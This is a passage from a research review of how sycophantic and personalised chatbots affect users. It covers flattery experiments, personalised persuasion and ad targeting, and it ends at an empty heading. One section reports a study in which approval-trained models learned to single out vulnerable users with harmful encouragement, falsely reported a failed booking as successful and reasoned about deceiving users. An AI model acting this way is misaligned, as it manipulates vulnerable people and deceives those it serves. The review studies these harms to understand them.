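The strongest evidence of harm to people's judgement comes from chatbots that knew nothing about their users beyond the current conversation. In the live experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified for half the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest.

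People whose chatbot had taken their side were more convinced that they had been right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour, by 0.49 points. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger there. A sycophantic reply raised people's conviction that they were right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. The effects were about the same whether the reply was friendly or machine-like, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written it.

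Participants liked the sycophantic model better. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They also described it as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical model that way. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. It would be unwise to rely on users to notice when a chatbot is flattering them.

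However, the live experiment's comparison exaggerates the effect of sycophancy, because the other chatbot was hostile to the user's case. The 1.03-point difference is between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. If a neutral chatbot would have left people halfway between, sycophancy accounts for only about half a point. It is also unclear who was at fault in these conflicts, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, which the researchers took from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

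A later experiment with 1,099 people did use a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after one conversation about a conflict, people who used sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used neutral AI. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both findings could be true. But it seems likely that part of the original effect came from the critical chatbot prompting people to reconsider.

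### Three weeks of being agreed with

Most of these experiments lasted one session. To study longer use, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, mostly choices they were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, a second model removed any affirming language from GPT-4o's answers. Every conversation began with a blank chat history.

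At the end of the trial, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent as much time with others as before. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Their statistical analysis supports this, but they did not vary how understood people felt, so they can't rule out that dissatisfaction with friends came first.

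The effect is small, and the study's main outcomes were mixed. Sycophantic AI narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask close friends and family, by 0.37 points (d = 0.19). But it had no significant effect on the other three primary outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above average. The last result contrasts with the experiments Hedrih describes, in which sycophantic chatbots inflated people's opinions of themselves. Satisfaction with social contact was a secondary measure, though the researchers had preregistered it and corrected for multiple tests.

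It is also unclear which chatbot caused the difference, because the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones in which the others reported their social satisfaction. The sycophantic AI may have lowered people's satisfaction, or talking things through with a neutral AI may have raised it.

A shorter experiment by the same team suggests how agreeable AI could affect friendships. After discussing a problem with a chatbot, 592 people rated how a conversation about it with someone close to them would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The second effect could be harmless if the problem was trivial, but it matters more when a friend would have raised an objection that the chatbot didn't.

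When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. They usually said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who preferred another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Sharing an opinion and sharing a temperament

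*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people prefer an AI that resembles them. A thousand people first answered questions about their personality and their opinion on a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money. They then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 instructed to be an extrovert or an introvert and to argue for or against.

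People found the AI more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted AI as less trustworthy and competent. This suggests that people like mirroring mainly when it concerns their opinions.

The AI in this experiment had no information about the person it was talking to. The researchers assigned its opinion at random, so it agreed with some people by chance. The result therefore shows how people respond to agreement, whatever its cause. Eder and colleagues reasonably infer that if people are more satisfied with real products that use a personalised assistant, some of the improvement may come from the assistant agreeing with them more rather than understanding their needs.

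### Telling exposure, agreement and personalisation apart

The trials changed different things, and only two of them gave some users' chatbots stored information about those users and withheld it from others.

| Trial | Length | Stored personal data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Varied | Not varied |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Varied | Changed along with warmth |
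| Cheng and colleagues | One session | None | Supportive or critical |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Up to three weeks | None | Supportive, neutral or challenging |
| Eder and colleagues | Three to five minutes | None | Shared or opposing opinion |

Three effects are relevant here: exposure is what changes with repeated use of the same chatbot, agreement is the difference between a supportive chatbot and a neutral one with the same information, and personalisation is the difference between a chatbot that has a person's data and one that doesn't. In the published trials, agreement raised users' trust but made them less willing to apologise and less satisfied with other people. Personalisation can't explain these results, because the chatbots had no stored data. The two trials that varied stored data found little effect on closeness or wellbeing.

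This doesn't show that personalisation is harmless, because personalisation and agreement can be connected in real products. If stored data makes a chatbot more agreeable, as tests of models suggest, it could do harm through agreement even if it had no other effect. For a rough estimate, suppose that the 0.19-point drop in social satisfaction found by Ibrahim and colleagues corresponds to going from no unwarranted agreement to constant agreement, and that the effect is proportional. The average rise in agreement of 7 percentage points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured when they added a profile would then lower satisfaction by about 0.01 points, which no trial would detect. The rise of 45 points that Jain and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower it by about 0.09. The size of any harm therefore probably depends heavily on the product.

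Personal data might also make agreement more powerful. General praise is easy to dismiss, but a user may be more convinced by a chatbot that says they were right to be angry *because* of what their sister did last year. The four-week trial came closest to testing this, since its relationship-seeking models were also more sycophantic on benchmarks. Their sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of multipliers than the trial used. But those models also joked and claimed to have feelings, so their effects can't be attributed to agreement. The memory effects that Kirk and colleagues emphasise are averaged over warm and cold models, which could hide an effect that occurs only with warm ones.

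A trial that varied both factors would need at least four groups: neutral or agreeable AI, each with or without the person's data. If A is 1 for an agreeable AI and P is 1 for one with personal data, the average outcome in each group is

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂P + b₃AP.

Here b₁ is the effect of agreement when the AI has no personal data, b₂ is the effect of personal data when the AI is neutral, and b₃ is the additional effect of combining the two. For social satisfaction, the three-week study provides two of the four averages, both without personal data: 5.70 for neutral AI and 5.51 for agreeable AI. Suppose that adding personal data left the neutral average at 5.70 but lowered the agreeable average to 5.30. Then b₂ would be zero and b₃ would be −0.21, meaning that personal data does no harm in a neutral assistant but makes an agreeable one worse. If personal data instead lowered both averages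 by 0.2, it would be harmful even in a neutral assistant, and making assistants less agreeable would not be enough to prevent that harm.

The combined effect is the hardest part to measure because it is a difference between two differences. A simple version of the trial would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a combined effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That is feasible, since Kirk and colleagues recruited more than 3,500 people across their studies.

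Researchers would have to give every group the same instructions apart from those on agreement, or they would repeat the problem with the memory group's first day. They would also have to check how agreeable the answers were, because personal data might make even the neutral AI more agreeable. Two more groups with no instructions on agreement, one with memory and one without, would show the total effect of memory in something closer to a real product. Another group could use an AI with a stranger's profile, to show how much users' sense of being understood depends on the AI having their own data.

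## How knowledge of a user can be used to influence them

The chatbots in those trials weren't selling anything, but someone who wants the user to buy or believe something could use the same personal data. That isn't always wrong. For example, if a firm that sells career coaching could see the profile of the woman who is thinking of leaving her job, it might tell her that a course costs $900 and that her savings would cover it, which would help her decide. Or it might write to her late at night that she has been loyal to everyone except herself. That message contains no information about coaching, and if it persuades her, it does so by appealing to something she already half believes about herself.

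Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Many researchers define it by secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but not always. A friend who plans a surprise party steers someone covertly without wronging them, so secrecy isn't enough to make influence exploitative. Nor is it required, since a salesman can exploit a customer by flattering them openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the Act's definitions, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

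Personal data can lead to manipulation in three ways. An outsider can tailor a message to the user, a model can learn from feedback which users it can exploit, and the company that runs an assistant can steer its users for profit.

### Messages tailored to a person

Advertisers have long tried to match messages to personalities, and language models make this easy. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to write adverts and political appeals for people with particular traits, then tested the messages on 1,788 people in seven experiments. The prompts were minimal, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

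Most of these comparisons show that extraverts like an ad written for extraverts more than introverts do. They don't show that the ad works better than a generic one, because the alternative was usually an ad for a different type of person. The last experiment was a fairer test because it compared personalised ads with generic ones. The researchers knew the personalities of 297 people from earlier surveys, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad aimed at their most unusual trait. Participants stated how much they would pay, but nobody bought anything. On a scale that went up to $2,000, people who saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. But the margin of error runs from about $5 to about $230, and when each person rated both ads, the difference was only $58. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5 and not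 significant.

A persuader can do more in a conversation than in an ad. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time (1.81/2.81).

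The 81% includes both the effect of personalisation and the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts isolates the effect of personal data. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the result is compatible with personal data making no difference or more than doubling the odds.

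A much larger project gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. They personalised the models in three ways:

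- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, to the prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that included these opinions along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any study. Other changes added more.

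| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power for training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| A reward model for persuasion, on open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data would add about a twentieth to that. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered far more, but accuracy fell as that number rose. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods shifted people by 15.9 points, with 30% of the model's claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Prompting the model to use moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than telling it to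 be as persuasive as it could.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies make different comparisons. A standard printed ad uses no information about its individual reader, so tailoring it to even one trait is an improvement. In a conversation of up to ten turns, people explain what they think and why, and a model with no stored data can respond to that. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured what personal data adds to what people reveal anyway.

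The subjects differ too. An extravert who reads about Rome's nightlife has learned something that bears on whether they would enjoy the trip. Fewer arguments about a tax depend on the reader's temperament in that way. (This also means that tailoring isn't manipulation in itself, because the Rome ad may have informed its readers better than the generic one did.)

The debate experiment is also too small to contradict the larger British experiments. If ratings in the British experiments had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is a guess, a gain of 0.43 points would correspond to roughly 3% higher odds. That is within the range Salvi and colleagues now report.

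This evidence doesn't rule out that personalisation can be powerful. An earlier study by Hackenburg found that tailoring political messages to people's demographics did not make them more persuasive. Critics warned against treating that result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and described their findings as a possible lower bound. All of these experiments used thin data, such as one trait, six facts, or an opinion with a short explanation, and none tested an assistant that had years of someone's conversations.

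Knowing about the tailoring may not be enough to protect people. In one experiment with 471 people, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed the effect. People can know about an influence and still respond to it, which is another reason not to define manipulation by secrecy.

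### Models that learn whom to exploit

A model can also learn to manipulate people even if no one asked it to. Training chatbots for human approval teaches them to agree with people in general, and a model that can tell its users apart might learn to treat some of them worse than others.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when those few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still advising everyone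 else properly.

Training for approval would lead a model to treat even so rare a group differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and they approve of harmful advice 90% of the time and sound advice 50% of the time. Everyone else approves of harmful advice 10% of the time and sound advice 80% of the time. A model that can't tell users apart gets 79.4% approval if it always gives sound advice and 11.6% if it always gives harmful advice, so it learns to give sound advice. A model that can tell them apart gets 80.2% by giving harmful advice only to the vulnerable users. To the company, this rise of less than one percentage point would look like a slight improvement in the product.

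Ordinary safety tests can miss this harmful behaviour because they contain few of the cues that set it off. In the experiments, the trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting where it backfired, the chatbot had learned to claim that a failed flight booking had succeeded. After the researchers filtered the data, it instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

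Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because a model usually has no information about them. Users lose that protection when a system stores data about them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system will often get more reward by influencing people when it can do so easily, and gains little from trying when it can't affect them much. Personal data plausibly makes influence easier.

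The models in these experiments are now very old, and the users were not real. Later evidence supports parts of the result. The GPT-4o update and Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude both suggest that real users sometimes reward harmful answers, but the update flattered people generally rather than singling out a vulnerable few. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. The researchers gave the agents those incentives, so the experiment shows that hidden incentives can affect real people but not that training creates them.

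There is still no evidence that an assistant on the market has learned to identify vulnerable users. Outsiders would find it hard to get such evidence, because the best place to look is the conversations used in training, which only the developer can see.

### Whether unintended mirroring can be manipulative

Nobody intended harm with the simulated therapist, or with the assistant that told a woman, based on her profile, that she was too loyal. Whether such behaviour counts as manipulation depends on how much intent the definition requires.

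The argument against calling mirroring manipulative when it serves no aim starts from how people ordinarily use the word. Someone who echoes a friend's opinions out of habit is a poor adviser, but few people would call them a manipulator, because they aren't trying to achieve anything by it. If every influence that bypasses judgement counted as manipulation, sad music and sunny weather would count too, and calling something manipulative would no longer mean it was wrong. The label would also imply that someone is to blame, when the cause may only be a badly written summary of the user.

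Some argue that intent doesn't require a human-like mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts a functional account, on which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Intent is included to separate accidents from systematic patterns, and excessive agreement is often systematic, since models learn it because it earns approval. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that when one side has a complete, searchable record and the other, the user, has only human memory, the side with the record gains authority over what happened between them, "even without malicious intent".

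The functional account has its own difficulty, because planning is hard to observe. When Williams and colleagues let their models write out their reasoning before answering, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the researchers were reluctant to treat it as proof of intent.

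A more practical test is to check what the assistant's answer depends on. If it repeats a line from a user's profile because the note was badly worded, that is a mistake. If its advice reliably changes with what each user will approve of, while the relevant facts stay the same, then training has shaped it to exploit people's liking for agreement. This seems manipulative even though nobody planned it. Whether the developer is to blame is a separate question that depends on what it knew. A company that discovers such a pattern and keeps it because users come back more often can no longer call the effect unintended.

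### Assistants that serve advertisers

Well before chatbots could remember their users, the philosopher Robert Clowes described how a company could take over part of someone's memory. His paper *The Internet Extended Person* (2020) updates a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man who relies on a notebook for what he can't remember. Clowes's "Cloud-Otto" instead uses a phone app, which stores his ten favourite places in New York and sends him to a different one each day. The company then emails him new terms, which he doesn't read properly. Under these terms, unless he pays or opts out, the app replaces his list with visitors' ten favourite places and each day picks whichever attraction got the best ratings that week. This is always the Empire State Building, so he goes there every day and believes that he is following his own list.

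Nobody in the story pays for placement, and Clowes allows that the design may not be malicious. But Cloud-Otto can't see how the app chooses, so he can't notice that it no longer serves his purposes. Clowes calls the ability to see this "reflective transparency". Without it, what seemed to be part of the person becomes more like a doppelganger, an impostor acting in his name. An assistant's memory could also stop serving its user without the user noticing. If a note says that a user likes small family-run hotels, and an update makes the assistant favour hotels that pay commission, its suggestions would still sound personal.

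OpenAI says that advertising in ChatGPT does not work like this. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records that it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI labels them, runs them on separate systems from the chat model, and says that they don't influence the model's answers. Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks, but not anyone's chats or memories.

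Personal data helps determine which ads ChatGPT shows. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company was still updating in October 2026, the system uses the current conversation, the ad itself and the advertiser's targeting choices. If a user has ad personalisation turned on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's responses to earlier ads. OpenAI said in February it would show the most relevant ad first, but the help page also lists advertisers' bids as a factor.

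Users can turn off ad personalisation, and the ads then depend mainly on the current conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt where users make this choice, and says that general location and device type are still used if they decline. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting a lower limit on free messages. Personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

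These rules prevent an advertiser from buying a sentence in an answer, but answers can still influence which ads a user sees. OpenAI lists the current conversation, "including personalized model responses", among the signals it may use. Suppose the woman asks again whether to leave her job, and ChatGPT agrees that she has stayed too long out of loyalty. An ad for career coaching would fit that conversation well. She would see it just after a sycophantic answer had made the purchase look sensible, even though OpenAI had kept all its promises.

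The ad system could also learn something like the exploitation seen in the last experiments, because it selects ads partly by their expected "outcomes". If people respond to loan ads most when they are anxious about money, a system that predicts responses well will tend to show them loan ads then. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. The help page has no information on how OpenAI treats conversations about debt or a painful breakup, or on whether a memory from a conversation about health can affect an ad in a later one about travel.

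In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, though it gave no figures. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence that users aren't being influenced, because people can keep trusting a product that steers them.

Rumage (2026) reports in *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* that, as of early February, Google had no plans for ads in Gemini but already showed them in its AI search tools, and Anthropic had decided against ads in Claude. Such positions can change, as OpenAI's did. Less than two years earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort.

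### Trust and disclosure

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains how a relationship with an assistant could make all of this easier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* separates the risks of a system that adapts to its user from those of a system with a human-like character:

| Source of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | Exposure of personal data, intimate inferences, addictive use, reinforcement of the user's biases |
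| Personality | Delusions fed by flattery, emotional dependency, less caution about privacy, impersonation of real people |

Knowledge of a user and the user's trust may be more harmful together than either is alone. A chatbot that remembers things can seem to understand and care about its user, who then tells it more. The company then has detailed information about someone who trusts its product. Companies have a commercial reason to want this, since personalisation can lengthen sessions and increase sales. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of someone who depends on an AI companion for emotional support. When the companion says it wants their connection to continue, the user may keep paying for the subscription.

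*Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* argues that safety frameworks that consider only a model's capabilities miss the risks created by what it knows about a user. A model may be harmless to a stranger but able to exploit someone whose family disputes it has on record.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for each step is thin. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues did not establish whether memory leads people to disclose more. More disclosure should produce a better profile, but two hours of interviewing did little to help models predict what people would do with money. A better profile should make a system more persuasive, but in the largest experiments personal data increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

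The link between trust and influence is uncertain. Salvi and colleagues found that participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they were debating a person. People may be less defensive with a machine, but participants gave their guesses after the debate, so they may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

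None of these studies measures the effect of long-term use, either. In the first of the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. When someone uses an assistant every day, small effects could add up over hundreds of conversations, or the person could learn to discount its advice. An experiment could test this by giving people an assistant for several months, with memory for half of them, and then having it favour one of two equally good products for a random half of each group. If memory and the trust that comes with it make people easier to steer, favouring a product should change more choices in the group with memory.

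## Which limits and design choices reduce the risks

The conversation in which an assistant told a woman that she was too loyal could have gone differently at several points. The software could have stored a different note, the model could have used the note more carefully, and the woman could have phrased her question so that it revealed less about the answer she hoped for. Some remedies deal with personal data, while others, which have more evidence behind them, deal with a general tendency to agree with users.

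### What to store, and for how long

"Stays too long out of loyalty" is an interpretation with no source or date. The software could have written, "On 3 May, after an argument with her manager, she said that she stays in jobs too long." That wording gives a model the information that the claim is hers and that she made it on a bad day. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, a summary that kept track of who said what removed about two-thirds of the sycophancy on moral questions, which directly supports this remedy. But this remedy does little about a model that would have agreed with her anyway.

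The way a company collects data also affects the risks. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers people's traits from their behaviour, but that explicit ratings do more to reinforce people's existing leanings. A company that replaces inferred notes with thumbs-up buttons may therefore reduce the privacy risks but reinforce those leanings more.

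Expiry dates would deal with old data. A note that someone feels like quitting could lapse after a week and a savings figure after a few months, while a nut allergy should stay. Renewal is difficult because if the assistant keeps bringing up loyalty, the woman will keep discussing it, and each discussion gives the software a reason to keep the note. It would be safer to renew a note only when the user raises the subject unprompted. The evidence for expiry is indirect. The changes in participants' answers in Park and colleagues' study show that notes go out of date, but not that deleting them improves advice.

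Storing less also limits what can leak. ICO's *Personalised AI*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, describes model inversion attacks, in which someone uses a model's outputs to extract its training data. For a personalised model, that data could include details of a user's finances. The regulator suggests techniques such as differential privacy, which obscures whether a particular person's data was used in training, but notes that this can make a model less effective. These techniques don't address flattery, because even a private profile can lead the model to flatter the user.

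### Profiles that users can edit

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes letting users view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, or reset the whole profile. Preferences that users write themselves would take priority over inferred ones, and the system would ask when it was unsure of a preference. This is a position paper and does not test these proposals. The main assistants already offer some of these controls.

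Editing works for mistakes the user can recognise. The woman would notice a wrong savings figure, but she wouldn't delete the note about loyalty, because she supplied it and believes it. Editing can even make mirroring worse, for example if a man removes an accurate note that three friends had complained about his temper and keeps the one about his patience.

### Conversations without memory

In a temporary chat with personalisation fully off, the answer depends almost entirely on the prompt. Stored opinions can't shape the reply, and the chatbot's earlier endorsements don't carry over into the new conversation. Keeping separate memories for work and private life would give some of the same protection with less inconvenience.

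But clearing the history does not change the model's general tendency to agree. In Jain and colleagues' tests, GPT 4.1 Mini excused most users even when it had no information about them. Clearing the history also removes useful corrections.

The choice of model also affects the risk. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested how models responded to someone who believed reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the researchers compared the models' replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

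Newer models are not always safer. DelusionEval, a Stanford University benchmark, gives a model a real user's transcript up to a certain message and has it write the next reply. Results did not improve steadily across all categories with larger models, newer models or longer reasoning. Because each test starts from the original transcript, the benchmark measures only single replies and can't show whether a better reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

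### Personal facts as context, not evidence

A profile should help a model decide what is relevant to a user without counting as evidence that the user is right. One way to do this would be to have the model first reach a conclusion without the profile, then adapt the answer to the user's circumstances and explain any change in the conclusion. This would still fail when an opinion looks like a fact, as with the woman's statement that her manager takes credit for her work.

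Wang and colleagues had models first reason about whether they needed the user's profile, which did more to stop irrelevant mentions of the user than to stop agreement. In *The Silicon Mirror*, Shah (2026) built a more elaborate system that did better on a narrower problem. It estimates the risk of sycophancy during a conversation and, when the risk is high, limits which parts of the context the model can use. It also looks for persuasion tactics in the user's messages, and a second step checks each draft and sends sycophantic ones back for rewriting.

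On 437 test scenarios, the system cut sycophantic answers from 9.6% to 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (from about 42 answers to 6) and from 46.0% to 14.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scenarios came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, so they didn't test questions with no answer key, such as whether someone should resign. Shah's figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much limiting the context contributed.

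### Instructions to disagree

Telling a model to challenge its user is much simpler, but a chatbot that always objects is as uninformative as one that always agrees. If it objects to 90% of both good and bad plans, an objection does not change the odds that a plan is bad (0.9/0.9 = 1). If it objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, an objection multiplies those odds by four (0.8/0.2 = 4).

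Developers need to test instructions to disagree on users who are right as well as on users who are wrong. The critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, for example, had to find fault with people whatever they had done. Such instructions also leave the stored profile unchanged, and the model may still phrase its objections in the user's own terms.

### Several voices in place of one

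Another approach is to give users more than one account of who they are. *InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on Dialogical Self Theory, which treats a person as a collection of inner positions, such as "I as dreamer" and "I as fearful", that talk to one another. Users create these inner voices with the AI, and each becomes a separate chatbot agent, shown as a lotus leaf on a pond. Users can arrange the leaves, listen to the agents talk and mediate between them.

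Jeon and colleagues first designed a group chat in which the voices argued, but abandoned it because it implied that one voice had to win. They next showed the voices as stones, but this made them look fixed and separate, so they settled on lotus leaves, which share roots under the water. They wanted quiet voices to get as much attention as dominant ones, and they wanted users to see their conflict from above instead of from inside it.

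Seventeen young adults choosing between two careers tried InnerPond, a system that uses several voices. Some moved from reacting to outside pressure towards asking which choice fitted their own values. The researchers built InnerPond to explore a design, not to measure its effectiveness, so the study doesn't establish that several voices lead to better decisions than one.

The design addresses the risk that one description in a profile can crowd out the others. Alongside the woman's loyal self, it might include one that fears interviews and one that likes the hospital. But all of them would still depend on her account of events, and none would include her manager's view of the last project. Three agents that repeat the same factual error could also be more convincing than one.

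### What users can do themselves

Users can ask about their own situation in the third person, for example by describing an administrator and a manager who disagree about credit for a project, without saying which of them is asking. As the earlier wealth-tax example suggests, hiding the user's side removes the cue that would lead the model to favour it. This argument is theoretical, and the model may still identify the user if the chatbot's memory records that she is an administrator who resents her manager. The user also still chooses which facts to include.

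There is better evidence for asking the model for the opposing case. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately less than half as often when a message invited criticism as when it seemed closed to criticism. A request such as "give me the best argument for staying" goes further because it requires the model to produce an opposing argument. However, the user may discount that argument because they asked for it.

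Consulting other people brings in information that neither the user nor the profile contains. Chandra and colleagues found that truthful chatbots and warnings reduce delusional spirals without eliminating them, but their simulated user had nobody else to ask. Suppose she gets a share m of her evidence from impartial people and the rest from a chatbot that is sycophantic with probability π. The chance that the next piece of evidence supports her false belief is then

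(1 − m)πb + 0.4(1 − (1 − m)π),

where b is her confidence in the belief. This is the original formula with π reduced to (1 − m)π. With π at 0.5, getting half her evidence from other people raises the tipping point, above which most of what she hears supports the falsehood, from 60% confidence to 80%. If two-thirds comes from other people, she never reaches it.

Real friends are not always impartial, and a friend who hears only one side of a story may agree as readily as an AI. Talking to friends also helps only if people do it, and a short experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that agreeable AI may discourage them.

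### Who should set the bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose that three parties, rather than users alone, decide how far a model adapts to its users. No party could override a limit set by a party above it.

| Tier | Who sets the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | Governments, through law | Incitement to genocide, child abuse material |
| Personalisation at the provider's discretion | Companies and developer communities | "Anti-woke" jokes, far-left or far-right values |
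| Free personalisation | Users | Reading level, style, what the model remembers |

Under the proposal, users could personalise whatever is technically possible, legal and allowed by the provider. Providers could set different limits, so someone who wanted a partisan chatbot might find one. Social media platforms combine law, company rules and personal settings in a similar way.

The proposal works better for offensive or dangerous content than for flattery. An answer that takes the woman's side against her manager is legal and would break few content policies, and it comes partly from memory, which the proposal leaves to users. Kirk and colleagues point out that individual harms such as reinforced biases become social ones when enough people suffer them, which could justify a limit in the middle tier. But the company would then set the limit on agreement, and it benefits when users come back.

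Gârbacea argues that accuracy and safety should be the same for everyone because mistakes there can hurt other people, whereas style, tone and emphasis can vary because they mainly affect the user. Gârbacea also calls for extra safeguards on subjects that involve values or vulnerable people. This division is useful, except that it lets emphasis vary, and perspective sycophancy works largely through emphasis. A model can get every fact about a wealth tax right and still mislead a supporter by giving the objections one line at the end.

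### When users prefer to be agreed with

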